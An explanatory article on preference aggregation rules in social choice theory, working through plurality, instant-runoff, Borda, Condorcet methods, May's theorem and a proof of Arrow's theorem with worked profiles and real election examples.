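# Preference aggregation rules for collective decisions

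## What is a preference aggregation rule?

A preference aggregation rule is a method for turning the preferences of several agents into a single choice that binds them all. Elections are the familiar case, but the agents can also be committee members or computer programs. Suppose Ana, Ben and their car's route-planning system must choose one of three routes: the coast road, the motorway or a mountain pass. Ana likes the coast best and the pass least. Ben wants the pass and can't stand the coast. The planner, which scores routes mostly by travel time, ranks the motorway first, the coast second and the pass last. The car can take only one route, so the choice binds all three even though their preferences differ.

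Preference aggregation problems belong to social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as a cluster of models and results about collective decisions rather than a single theory. Most of those results use the same few definitions.

### The formal setting

The agents form a set N = {1, 2, …, n}, and the options form a set X. In the car, n = 3 and X contains the three routes. Each agent has a preference, which is a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Complete means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if Ana finds the coast at least as good as the motorway, and the motorway at least as good as the pass, then she finds the coast at least as good as the pass.

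A ranking gives only the order, so it doesn't show whether Ben mildly dislikes the coast or dreads it. A utility is a number that also shows how strong a preference is, but economists have long disputed whether comparing these numbers between agents is meaningful.

A profile is the full list of preferences, one entry for each agent. This is the profile in the car:

| | Ana | Ben | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
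| First | coast | pass | motorway |
| Second | motorway | motorway | coast |
| Third | pass | coast | pass |

An aggregation rule is a function f that takes a profile (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ), where Rᵢ is the ranking of agent i, and returns an option from X. It has to give an answer for every profile it might meet, and today's is only one of them. A ranking rule takes the same input but returns a collective ranking of all the options. One could, for instance, compare the routes two at a time by majority. Ben and the planner prefer the motorway to the coast, Ana and the planner prefer the motorway to the pass, and the same two prefer the coast to the pass. That gives motorway, coast, pass. (Majorities don't always line up so neatly, which is where much of the trouble in this subject starts.)

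A ranking rule can also be used to make a choice, by taking whatever it ranks first. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that a choice does not generally determine a ranking, because the winner alone does not settle the order of the other options.

Aggregation rules can produce ties. Plurality, for example, picks the option that the most agents rank first. In the car example, exactly one agent ranks each of the three routes first, so plurality returns all three. Theorists call a rule resolute if it always returns a single option. Plurality is resolute only with a tie-breaker, such as alphabetical order or a coin toss.

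The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two consequences of calling the rule a function. First, a function specifies only which output goes with each input, so two different counting procedures are the same rule if they always produce the same results. Second, a function covers a fixed set of agents. Majority rule among two agents is therefore, strictly, a different function from majority rule among three, and neither determines the outcome if a fourth agent joins. A voting rule in the ordinary sense is a family of such functions, one for each group size.

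The table view also lets us count the rules. Three routes can be ranked in six ways without ties, so three agents can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A resolute rule assigns one of the three routes to each profile, which makes 3²¹⁶ possible rules, or roughly a 1 followed by 103 zeros. Nearly all of them are absurd, such as the rule that sends the car over the pass except when all three agents rank the pass first. We need to impose conditions to narrow these down to a rule that anyone would accept.

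### A definition from artificial intelligence

AI researchers adopted this setting for groups that mix people and machines. In a position paper, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) describe collective decision making as involving agents who express preferences over a shared set of possible outcomes, and a preference aggregation rule that "chooses one of the options to best satisfy the agents' preferences". They mainly propose that such systems should also respect ethical principles and safety constraints, because preferences alone may lead to outcomes that respect neither.

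The definition matches the formal setting except for the words "best satisfy", which can mean different things. In the car example, each route is one person's first choice, so the three routes tie if the phrase means getting the most first places. If it means winning every majority comparison, the motorway is best. So the definition doesn't select a rule. Each rule is better described as a proposal about what "best satisfy" should mean.

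The purpose of the rule is also ambiguous. It can be a voting method, by which a group reaches a decision, or a method of evaluation, by which an official ranks states of society from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction through the work of the economist Amartya Sen and notes that rankings alone are easier to defend as the input to a vote than to an evaluation. An official judging which route is best for the group, for example, would have good reason to ask how bad the coast road would be for Ben, which his ranking doesn't show.

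Greene and colleagues also warn against applying election theory to machines unchanged. An election usually has many voters and few candidates, while a group of software agents may have far more options than members, and those options are often combinations of features. Preferences may be missing or imprecise, and an agent may find two options incomparable, which violates completeness. A planner with no data on snow at the pass is a mild example.

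### Games, bargaining and ballots

Collective choice in this sense differs from a game, in which each agent picks its own action and the outcome depends on the combination. If Ana, Ben and the planner each controlled a separate vehicle, each would choose a road instead of deciding on a shared route, and who got stuck in traffic would depend on all three choices. Under an aggregation rule, each agent only submits a ranking. Agents can choose their rankings strategically, which makes voting itself a game, but the rule still selects one outcome for everyone.

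In bargaining, each party can refuse. If talks break down, a fallback takes effect, such as everyone staying at home, and Ben can use that threat to extract a concession. An ordinary aggregation rule gives him no such power, because the others can outvote him. But a rule that keeps the car in the garage unless all three agree on a route gives each agent a veto and so comes close to bargaining. The two theories developed side by side. *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, groups John Nash's 1950 paper on the bargaining problem with the founding work on aggregation, because both start from precisely stated requirements and work out what follows.

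Preference aggregation rules belong with voting rather than with markets. In *Social Choice and the Mathematics of Manipulation*, Taylor quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 remark that a capitalist democracy has essentially two ways of making social choices, voting and the market mechanism.

A ballot is the preference an agent reports, which may differ from the agent's true preference. The rule uses only the ballots. Suppose the group uses plurality and breaks ties alphabetically. If everyone votes honestly, the coast wins, which is Ben's worst outcome. If Ben instead reports the motorway as his favourite, it gets two first places and wins, and he truly prefers it to the coast. Any claim that a rule satisfies the agents' preferences therefore applies to their reported preferences, and to their true preferences only to the extent that the reports are honest.

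The distinction is harder to draw with a machine. The planner's ballot comes from a scoring function, and if the traffic data are stale, the ballot will differ from the one the function would produce with good data. The ballot is then wrong even though nobody tried to gain anything by it.

### Demands on a rule

Theorists narrow down the possible rules by stating properties that a reasonable rule should have. Five terms come up often. The first four describe such properties, and the last, dictatorship, describes one to avoid.

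Anonymity requires that the outcome stay the same when agents exchange ballots. If Ana and Ben swap rankings, the car still takes the same road. A rule that counts the planner's ballot twice violates anonymity. The requirement is contentious in a group that includes both people and software, because many people would want a human passenger's ballot to count for more than a program's.

Neutrality is the same idea applied to options. If every agent swaps the coast and the motorway on its ballot, the two must also swap places in the outcome. A rule that keeps to the motorway unless all three agents rank some other route above it is not neutral. People sometimes want a rule that favours one option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury, where the presumption of innocence favours one verdict by design.

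Pareto efficiency forbids choosing an option when every agent prefers some other option to it. If all three agents rank the coast above the pass, the car must not take the pass. This requirement is weak, and it excludes nothing in the profile above because each route is some agent's favourite. But a rule can still violate it. Suppose all three agents rank the motorway first, the coast second and the pass third. Plurality picks the motorway, which is Pareto efficient. But if plurality is used to rank all the routes, it ties the coast with the pass because neither gets any first places, even though everyone prefers the coast.

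Monotonicity requires that extra support never make a winning option lose. If the motorway wins and Ana then moves it from second place to first, changing nothing else, the motorway must still win. This requirement seems hard to object to, yet some rules in real use violate it, including instant-runoff voting.

A dictatorship is a rule under which the outcome is always one particular agent's favourite, whatever the others report. An example is "Always take the route that the planner ranks first". An agent that gets its favourite in some profiles but not all is not a dictator. A dictatorship is neutral, Pareto efficient and monotonic, so anonymity is the only one of the four demands it fails. Lists of requirements therefore often include a separate clause to exclude it.

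These demands can conflict even in tiny cases. Without Ben and the pass, there are only two voters and two roads. Ana wants the coast and the planner wants the motorway. If they exchange ballots, the outcome must stay the same by anonymity. But swapping the names of the two roads on both ballots would produce the same new profile, so the outcome must switch by neutrality. No single road can meet both requirements, so a rule that is anonymous and neutral has to return a tie. Every way of breaking the tie therefore has a drawback. A fixed order of the options breaks neutrality, and a casting vote for Ana breaks anonymity. A coin toss treats everyone alike, but the profile no longer determines the outcome.

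When three agents choose between two roads and ties can't occur, majority rule is the only resolute rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity. Suppose that another such rule picks the coast although only one agent wants it. By neutrality and anonymity, the rule must also pick the motorway whenever only one agent wants the motorway. Now suppose that, in the first case, one of the two motorway supporters switches to the coast. The coast has gained support, so it still wins by monotonicity. But the motorway now has a single supporter, so the rule must pick it too, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is resolute. The same reasoning excludes a rule that picks a road nobody wants.

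Kenneth May proved the general result in 1952, for any number of agents and with ties allowed, using a stronger form of monotonicity under which one changed vote is enough to break a tie. His result makes a strong case for majority rule when there are two options. With three or more, the well-known rules can give different results, and Arrow proved that no ranking rule satisfies all of a short list of plausible conditions.

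### Where the theory came from

People have discovered and forgotten these ideas several times. McLean's *Precursors to Public Choice* (2019) traces this history, whose early figures include Pliny the Younger in ancient Rome and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull. The debate that still shapes the field began in eighteenth-century France. In 1770 the engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed awarding points by rank, as an improvement on plurality. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred majority contests between pairs of options, and in a 1785 essay he showed that these can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For a long time, writers mostly proposed particular rules or criticized them by example. Brandt and colleagues date the change to 1951, when Arrow set up a framework that covered all possible rules and asked which of them could meet stated requirements. Computer scientists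 joined in the late 1980s. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some rules, finding a false ballot that benefits the agent casting it can be computationally very hard. The same line of work showed that under some rules even finding the winner can take a prohibitive amount of computation. The name "computational social choice" dates from the announcement of a workshop held in Amsterdam in 2006.

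## How do the main rules work, and why do they pick different winners?

### Two options

When a group has only two options, majority rule picks the one that more agents prefer and declares a tie when support is equal. May's theorem shows that it is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness, a stronger form of monotonicity, means that if an option wins or ties and one agent then switches to it, it becomes the sole winner.

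*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) gives a proof for groups of any size that follows the same steps as the three-agent argument about the coast and the motorway. Suppose that 55 of 100 agents prefer the motorway, 40 prefer the coast and 5 are indifferent, and that the coast wins or ties. By anonymity and neutrality, the motorway must then win or tie when the numbers are reversed. But if fifteen motorway supporters switch to the coast one at a time, the numbers are reversed, and positive responsiveness makes the coast the sole winner. This is a contradiction, so the motorway must be the sole winner in the original case. When support is equal, the outcome has to be a tie, for the same reason as with Ana and the planner.

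Each condition is needed. A rule that always declares a tie is anonymous and neutral, and only positive responsiveness excludes it. Without neutrality, a group could require a two-thirds majority for leaving the motorway. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) includes a version of May's theorem for such quota rules. Because ballots show only the order of preferences, 51 voters with mild preferences outvote 49 with desperate ones under majority rule.

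### Majorities that run in a circle

The obvious way to extend majority rule to three or more options is to hold a majority vote on every pair. Theorists call an option that beats every other option in these votes a Condorcet winner. Sometimes there isn't one. Condorcet's example needs only three agents:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | a |
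| Third | c | a | b |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer a to b, agents 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and agents 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Whatever the group picks, two of the three agents would rather have the same other option. This happens even though each agent's own ranking is consistent, because a different pair of agents makes up the majority each time.

How often this happens depends on where the ballots come from. Of the 216 profiles possible with three agents and three options, twelve are cycles, because a cycle can run in two directions and its three rankings can be assigned to the agents in six ways. So if every ranking is equally likely, about 5.6 percent of profiles have no Condorcet winner. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) reports that as the number of agents grows without limit, the share approaches 8.8 percent with three options, about 25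 percent with five and about 49 percent with ten. The share for three options would be 25 percent if the three majority votes were independent and evenly split, since two of their eight possible outcomes are cycles. It is lower because every ballot is a ranking, so an option that beats one rival is more likely than not to beat the other as well.

Political elections produce far fewer cycles than random ballots do. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but 2 of 538 ranked elections in the United States, all but 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and all 328 Australian elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys instead of ballots. It took respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale in 59 countries and converted them into rankings for 253 national elections. It found a single cycle,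 in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and weighting the sample to correct for under-represented groups removed it.

A likely reason is that voters roughly agree on what the contest is about. Suppose everyone sees three parties on a line from left to right and prefers parties closer to their own position. Then nobody ranks the centre party last, so Condorcet's cycle can't arise, because it requires each option to be ranked last by someone. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such preferences, called single-peaked, guarantee a Condorcet winner for any number of options on the line (ties aside).

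Condorcet winners are less common in other kinds of group decision. In about 22,000 polls from an online voting service, Todd and Volić found one in only 74 percent, although many of these polls are small, so some of the rest are probably ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of a broad collection of elections, but only 37 percent of those that rank cities. The low rate of cycles in national politics is therefore weak evidence about a group whose options don't lie along one dimension.

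### One profile, five winners

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, well-known rules may choose another option. The profile below has 55 agents and five options. Each column shows one ranking, headed by the number of agents who hold it.

| | 18 agents | 12 agents | 10 agents | 9 agents | 4 agents | 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C | D | E | E |
| Second | D | E | B | C | B | C |
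| Third | E | D | E | E | D | D |
| Fourth | C | C | D | B | C | B |
| Fifth | B | A | A | A | A | A |

Plurality picks A, with 18 first places. The other 37 agents all rank A last.

A two-option runoff takes the two options with the most first places and holds a majority vote between them. Here the finalists are A and B. Everyone who didn't put A first prefers B to A, so B wins 37 to 18. But B reached the runoff only because it had 12 first places to C's 10.

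Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next remaining choice. This repeats until one option holds more than half the ballots.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | out |
| 4 | 18 | out | 37 | out | out |

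E drops out first, and four of its ballots go to B and two to C. D drops out next, and its nine ballots move C from third place to first. When B drops out, all sixteen of its ballots go to C because those agents rank C above A, so C wins 37 to 18.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. With five options, a first place earns four points and a last place earns none. D wins with 136 points, followed by E with 134, C with 107, B with 101 and A with 72.

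The remaining option, E, is the Condorcet winner. The next table shows how many agents prefer each row's option to each column's.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

E beats every rival, though it beats D by only 28 to 27. A loses every contest, which makes the plurality winner the Condorcet loser. The row totals are the Borda scores, and this is no coincidence, since a Borda point records exactly one agent preferring an option to one other option. Borda and Condorcet therefore work from the same table. D comes out ahead on total points mainly because it beats C by 43 to 12, while E beats C by only 36 to 19. If C weren't on the ballot, E would win the Borda count by 98 to 93. (The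 demand that such a third option should make no difference is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is central to Arrow's theorem.)

Plurality and Borda belong to one family, the scoring rules. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, define a scoring rule by a list of weights, one for each place on the ballot, that never increase from first place to last:

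1 = s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ = 0

An option's score is the sum, over all places j, of the weight sⱼ times the number of agents who rank the option in place j. Plurality uses the weights 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Borda uses evenly spaced weights of 1, ¾, ½, ¼, 0, which are the points above divided by four. The veto rule uses 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, so it penalises only last places. In this profile, C, D and E tie under the veto rule because nobody ranks them last.

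Bucklin voting, which several American cities used in the early twentieth century, starts by counting first places. If no option has a majority, second places are added, and then third places if there is still no majority (McCune and Wilson, 2026, *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*). Here D is in the top two on 27 ballots, one short of a majority. When third places are added, E is in the top three on all 55 ballots and wins.

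Approval voting uses a different ballot, on which each agent marks every option it finds acceptable. The option with the most marks wins. Rankings alone don't determine the winner, because they don't show which options each agent finds acceptable. If all 55 agents mark their top two options, D wins with 27 marks. If they all mark their top three, E wins with 55. Any of the five options can win, even when every agent who marks an option also marks everything it ranks higher. If all agents mark only their favourite, A wins. If the 14 agents who rank B second also mark B, and the rest still mark only their favourite, B wins with 26. If instead the 11 agents who rank C second also mark C, C wins with 21.

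The rules have also picked different winners in real elections. Todd and Volić describe the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, where the Republican Kurt Wright had the most first places, the Progressive Bob Kiss won under the city's instant-runoff system, and the Democrat Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. Such disagreements are not the norm. In the broad collection of elections behind *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, instant-runoff picked the Condorcet winner in 94 percent of the elections that had one, a two-option runoff in 93 percent, and plurality and Borda in 88 percent each. The city rankings were again the hard case, and plurality's figure there was only 46 percent.

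### Rules that extend pairwise majority

Several rules pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and differ only in how they handle cycles. A 19-agent example from McCune and Wilson shows how they work. Six agents rank the options X Y Z, eight rank them Y Z X, four Z X Y and one Z Y X. So X beats Y by 10 to 9, Y beats Z by 14 to 5, and Z beats X by 13 to 6.

Copeland's rule scores each option by its wins minus its losses. Each option here has one win and one loss, so all three tie. This tie occurs in every three-option cycle because the rule ignores margins.

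Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. X's worst defeat is by 7 votes, Z's is by 9 and Y's is by 1, so Y wins. Holliday and Pacuit describe the minimax winner as the option closest to being a Condorcet winner, in the sense that it would need the fewest extra agents to become one. Here, two more agents who rank Y first would be enough.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, builds a full ranking by considering majorities from strongest to weakest. It accepts Y over Z (a margin of 9) and then Z over X (7). Accepting X over Y (1) would create a cycle, so the rule discards that result. The ranking is Y, Z, X, so Y wins.

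Kemeny's rule compares every possible ranking with the ballots. A ranking scores one point each time an agent puts a pair of options in the same order. The ranking Y Z X scores 14 + 13 + 9 = 36 out of a possible 57, and the next best, X Y Z, scores 30, so Y wins again. The number of rankings grows very quickly as options are added, and finding the best one can become impractical.

Minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny agree because, as Holliday and Pacuit note, these rules coincide when there are three options, apart from ties. In a perfectly balanced cycle such as Condorcet's own, all three rules produce a tie and need a tie-breaker. Instant-runoff, by contrast, removes Z in the 19-agent profile and elects X by 10 to 9, although X has the lowest Borda score of the three. McCune and Wilson estimated that instant-runoff elects a candidate who is weakest by this or a similar measure at most 5 percent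 of the time in most of their models, with larger figures only for extremely polarised electorates.

With four or more options, rules that extend pairwise majority can pick different winners. Harrison-Trainor gives a case in which three options beat one another in a cycle, by margins of 7, 9 and 11, and each of them also beats a fourth option by 5 votes or fewer. The fourth option loses every contest but wins under minimax, because its worst defeat is smaller than that of any other option. This can't happen under ranked pairs, because an option that loses every contest can't be part of a cycle, so the rule accepts all its defeats and places it last.

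Cycles in real elections tend to have small margins. In a 2022 Oakland school-board race, by Todd and Volić's count, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson's loss is the smallest of the three, so minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny all choose him. Instant-runoff also elected him, after officials corrected a counting error that had first given the seat to Resnick. Borda would have narrowly chosen Resnick if candidates left off a ballot share the remaining points equally, because his margins sum to +258 and Hutchinson's to +253.

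The other American case is the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, which McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, calls the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner. Robin Wonsley Worlobah won under instant-runoff. She beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. On these margins minimax and ranked pairs choose Arab. (A summary table in *BallotRank* lists Worlobah under both rules, which doesn't fit the margins in the same paper.)

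### What each kind of rule gives up

Suppose two halves of a club vote separately and both choose the coast. It would be odd if the mountain pass won when the same ballots were counted together. The mathematician Peyton Young called a rule consistent if this never happens. When ties are possible, consistency requires that if some options win in both groups, exactly those options win in the merged group. Scoring rules are consistent because the two groups' scores are added together. In the 1970s, Young proved the harder converse, that any anonymous, neutral and consistent rule must be a scoring rule if it also satisfies continuity, a technical condition ensuring that enough copies of one group can outweigh a fixed smaller group.

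So instant-runoff and all the Condorcet rules must fail consistency. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) shows this for instant-runoff with ballots from a 2022 Alaska Senate race. Cathy Giessel won, but the ballots can be divided into two piles so that Roger Holland would win both. Another division does the same for Roselynn Cacy. These piles are artificial and don't correspond to real districts. But inconsistency makes counting harder in practice, because local offices can't simply report each candidate's total, as they can under plurality or Borda. Officials have to combine the full ballot data to find the instant-runoff winner.

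Nine agents are enough to show that Condorcet rules conflict with consistency. In one group, two agents rank a c b, two rank c b a and two rank b a c. These rankings form a balanced cycle, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie. In another group, two agents rank a b c and one ranks b a c, which makes a the Condorcet winner. Consistency requires a to win when the groups merge. But among all nine agents, b beats both a and c by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet rule must choose b.

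Condorcet rules can also leave an agent worse off for voting honestly than for not voting. Hervé Moulin showed in 1988 that every Condorcet rule sometimes does this when there are at least four options and 25 agents. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of agents to 12 using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. They also used it to find a Condorcet rule that avoids the problem for four options and up to 11 agents, so the bound of 12 cannot be lowered.

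Under minimax, an agent can get a worse result by voting, even with only seven agents. Suppose there are six agents at first. One ranks a b d c, one d c a b, two b d c a and two c a b d. The worst defeats of b and c are by 2 votes each, and those of a and d are by 4, so b and c tie. Suppose the tie-breaker favours b. A seventh agent then joins with the ranking a b c d. Its ballot increases b's defeat by a to 3 votes and reduces c's worst defeat to 1, so c wins, although the new agent prefers b to c. If the tie-breaker favours c instead, the same problem occurs when the new agent ranks d c b a.

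Instant-runoff can also penalise voters for taking part, and it violates monotonicity, which means that extra support can make a winner lose. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reports both failures in Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. Mary Peltola received 75,799 first places, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. If 6,000 voters who listed only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated before Begich. Most of her ballots with a second choice named Begich, and he would have beaten Peltola in the final round despite her 6,000 extra first places.

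The same election shows that voting can hurt the voter. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won. Because they voted, Peltola, their last choice, won instead.

These failures seem to be rare in practice. Graham-Squire and McCune reached this conclusion after searching 182 American elections in which no candidate had an initial majority. *The Australian Vote* (2025) models three-candidate contests and estimates that less than 3 percent of possible elections are open to any monotonicity failure. It also finds that, as in Alaska, when extra support makes the instant-runoff winner lose, the original winner was not the Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet winner wins after the ballots change.

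### The case for Borda and the case for Condorcet

Defenders of Borda can point to the nine-agent example above, where the six ballots in the balanced cycle put every option in every place equally often. Donald Saari, a mathematician who has long argued for the Borda count, holds that such ballots should cancel out, much as two opposite votes cancel under majority rule. They do cancel under Borda, where a wins with or without them, but under a Condorcet rule they change the winner from a to b. Borda also satisfies monotonicity, never leaves an agent worse off for taking part, and never elects an option that loses every pairwise vote. Such an option gets fewer than half the points at stake in each of its contests, so its total is below the average and it cannot win. In the 55-agent profile, the average is 110 points and A has 72.

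The standard objection to Borda is that it can pass over a majority's favourite. If three agents rank a b c and two rank b c a, b wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five agents put a first. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) tested five versions of the rule on 421 American elections and found this failure to be rare or absent, depending on the version. But it found more elections under Borda than under instant-runoff in which some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates or by moving a compromise candidate to the top. This matters because misreporting is a more serious worry for Borda than for most rules.

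The case for Condorcet rules builds on May's theorem. If the 55 agents adopt D, a majority of them prefer E, and May's conditions would select E in a choice between the two. A Condorcet winner also still wins when losing options leave the ballot, which protects it from spoilers. Holliday and Pacuit turn this into a theorem for three options. To May's conditions they add near immunity to spoilers, under which a new losing option can't make a sole winner lose if that winner beats it head to head. They also require that a new agent who ranks the winner first can't make it lose. Any rule that meets these conditions and two less contentious ones must choose among the minimax winners. This makes Moulin's result a little less troubling, because under minimax an agent who votes may get a worse outcome but never causes its own favourite to lose.

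Opponents answer that E's majority over D is a single agent, and that a Condorcet rule treats it like a landslide. They can also point to the failures of consistency and participation. Condorcet rules do better in actual elections than those theorems might suggest. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD)'s *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* found that Condorcet methods and instant-runoff performed best against spoilers, undesirable strategic voting and weak winners in about 4,000 real ranked-ballot elections. The two also agreed in the overwhelming majority of cases. IMD nonetheless sees practical advantages in instant-runoff.

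In the 55-agent profile, Borda picks D instead of the Condorcet winner, E, because of how the agents rank C. Seven more agents rank D above C than rank E above C, and without those seven points D would lose the Borda count. A supporter of Borda sees those points as evidence of how highly the group values D. A supporter of Condorcet replies that the group is choosing between D and E, so opinions of C should not affect the choice.

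## Can one rule meet a few basic demands at once?

The dispute over the 55-agent profile is about whether opinions of C should affect the group's order of D and E. Kenneth Arrow formalized the view that they should not as a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He showed that, among ranking rules for three or more options, only dictatorships satisfy both this condition and a few demands that look even more modest.

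### The theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to any finite group of agents and any set of at least three options. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the conditions on a ranking rule are these:

1. It accepts every possible profile. Three agents facing three options can produce 2,197 of them once ballots may contain ties.
2. It always returns a complete and transitive collective ranking, possibly with ties.
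3. It is Pareto efficient. If every agent prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
4. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The collective order of x and y depends only on how each agent orders x and y. If two profiles match on that pair, agent by agent, the rule must order the pair the same way in both.

Any rule that meets all four demands has a dictator. For a ranking rule, a dictator is an agent whose preference for any x over any y puts x above y in the collective ranking, whatever the others report.

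*Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) stresses that the conditions don't require agents or options to count equally, so giving Ana's ballot more weight than the planner's still doesn't let a rule meet them all without a dictator. This holds only when there are at least three options. With two options and an odd number of agents, majority rule meets every condition and has no dictator.

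### The proof

The proof concerns which groups of agents can force a result. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every member prefers x to y. It is nearly decisive for x over y if this happens at least when everyone outside the group prefers y to x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the first idea to Arrow and the second to Amartya Sen. Because the conditions don't include monotonicity, it takes a proof to show that a group that wins against total opposition also wins against partial opposition.

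Suppose a group G is nearly decisive for the coast over the motorway. Take any profile in which all members of G prefer the coast to the pass, while the other agents order those two roads however they like. Now move only the motorway. On the ballots of G, put it between the coast and the pass, and on all other ballots put it above both. Three things follow:

- G prefers the coast to the motorway and everyone else disagrees, so the coast ranks above the motorway.
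- Every agent prefers the motorway to the pass, so by Pareto efficiency the motorway ranks above the pass.
- By transitivity, the coast ranks above the pass.

Moving the motorway didn't change how anyone ordered the coast and the pass, so by independence the coast also ranked above the pass in the original profile. G is therefore decisive for the coast over the pass, however the others vote.

A mirror-image argument shows that the first road in the pair can also be replaced. In a profile where G prefers the pass to the motorway, the coast can be moved between them on G's ballots and below both on the rest. Everyone then prefers the pass to the coast, and G's preference for the coast over the motorway prevails, so the pass ranks above the motorway. Since either road can be replaced by a third, a few replacements are enough to get from one pair to any other. For instance, coast over motorway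 leads to coast over pass, then to motorway over pass, and then to motorway over coast. A group that is nearly decisive for one pair is therefore decisive for all of them.

The next step is to shrink the group. Take a decisive group with at least two members, split it into two non-empty parts, and give the agents these ballots:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | coast | motorway | pass |
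| Second | motorway | pass | coast |
| Third | pass | coast | motorway |

This is Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of single agents. Both parts prefer the motorway to the pass, so the motorway ranks above the pass. If the coast also ranks above the pass, Part 1 has prevailed against everyone else, since only its members prefer the coast to the pass. By independence, Part 1 prevails in every profile with the same split, so it is nearly decisive for that pair and therefore decisive for all pairs. If the coast does not rank above the pass, the motorway ranks above the coast by transitivity. Only Part 2 prefers the motorway to the coast, so Part 2 is decisive by the same argument. In either case, one of the two smaller groups is decisive.

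Pareto efficiency makes the group of all agents decisive. Splitting this group repeatedly must end with a single decisive agent, who is a dictator.

The last step depends on the group being finite. *Computability of simple games* (2007) describes rules for infinite groups that satisfy Pareto efficiency and independence and return consistent rankings. The same construction gives a dictatorship when the group is finite.

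Condorcet's cycle is the main obstacle to meeting these demands at once. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the theorem to show that if a rule accepts every profile, satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence, and has no dictator, then some profile makes its collective preferences cyclic, with majority rule as the best-known case.

### One changed ballot

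The Borda count accepts every profile, returns a transitive ranking, is Pareto efficient and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. The violation appears in the 55-agent profile if just one of the twelve agents who rank the options B E D C A reports E B C A D instead.

| Borda score | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 72 | 101 | 107 | 136 | 134 |
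| After | 73 | 100 | 108 | 134 | 135 |

This agent moved B, C and A between E and D on its own ballot. It still ranks E above D, and nobody else changed anything, yet E has gone from trailing D to leading it.

Plurality also violates independence. If all twelve of those agents swap B and E, E goes from 6 first places to 18 and overtakes C, which has 10, even though no agent changes the order of C and E. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies independence.

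### Was independence a reasonable demand?

Arrow defended the condition with a story about a candidate who dies after the votes are in. The choice among the survivors, he argued, shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that the story misses its target, because an option disappears while preferences stay the same. Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same options. (Removing C from the 55-agent ballot, which also puts E ahead of D under Borda, is likewise a related test rather than the same one.)

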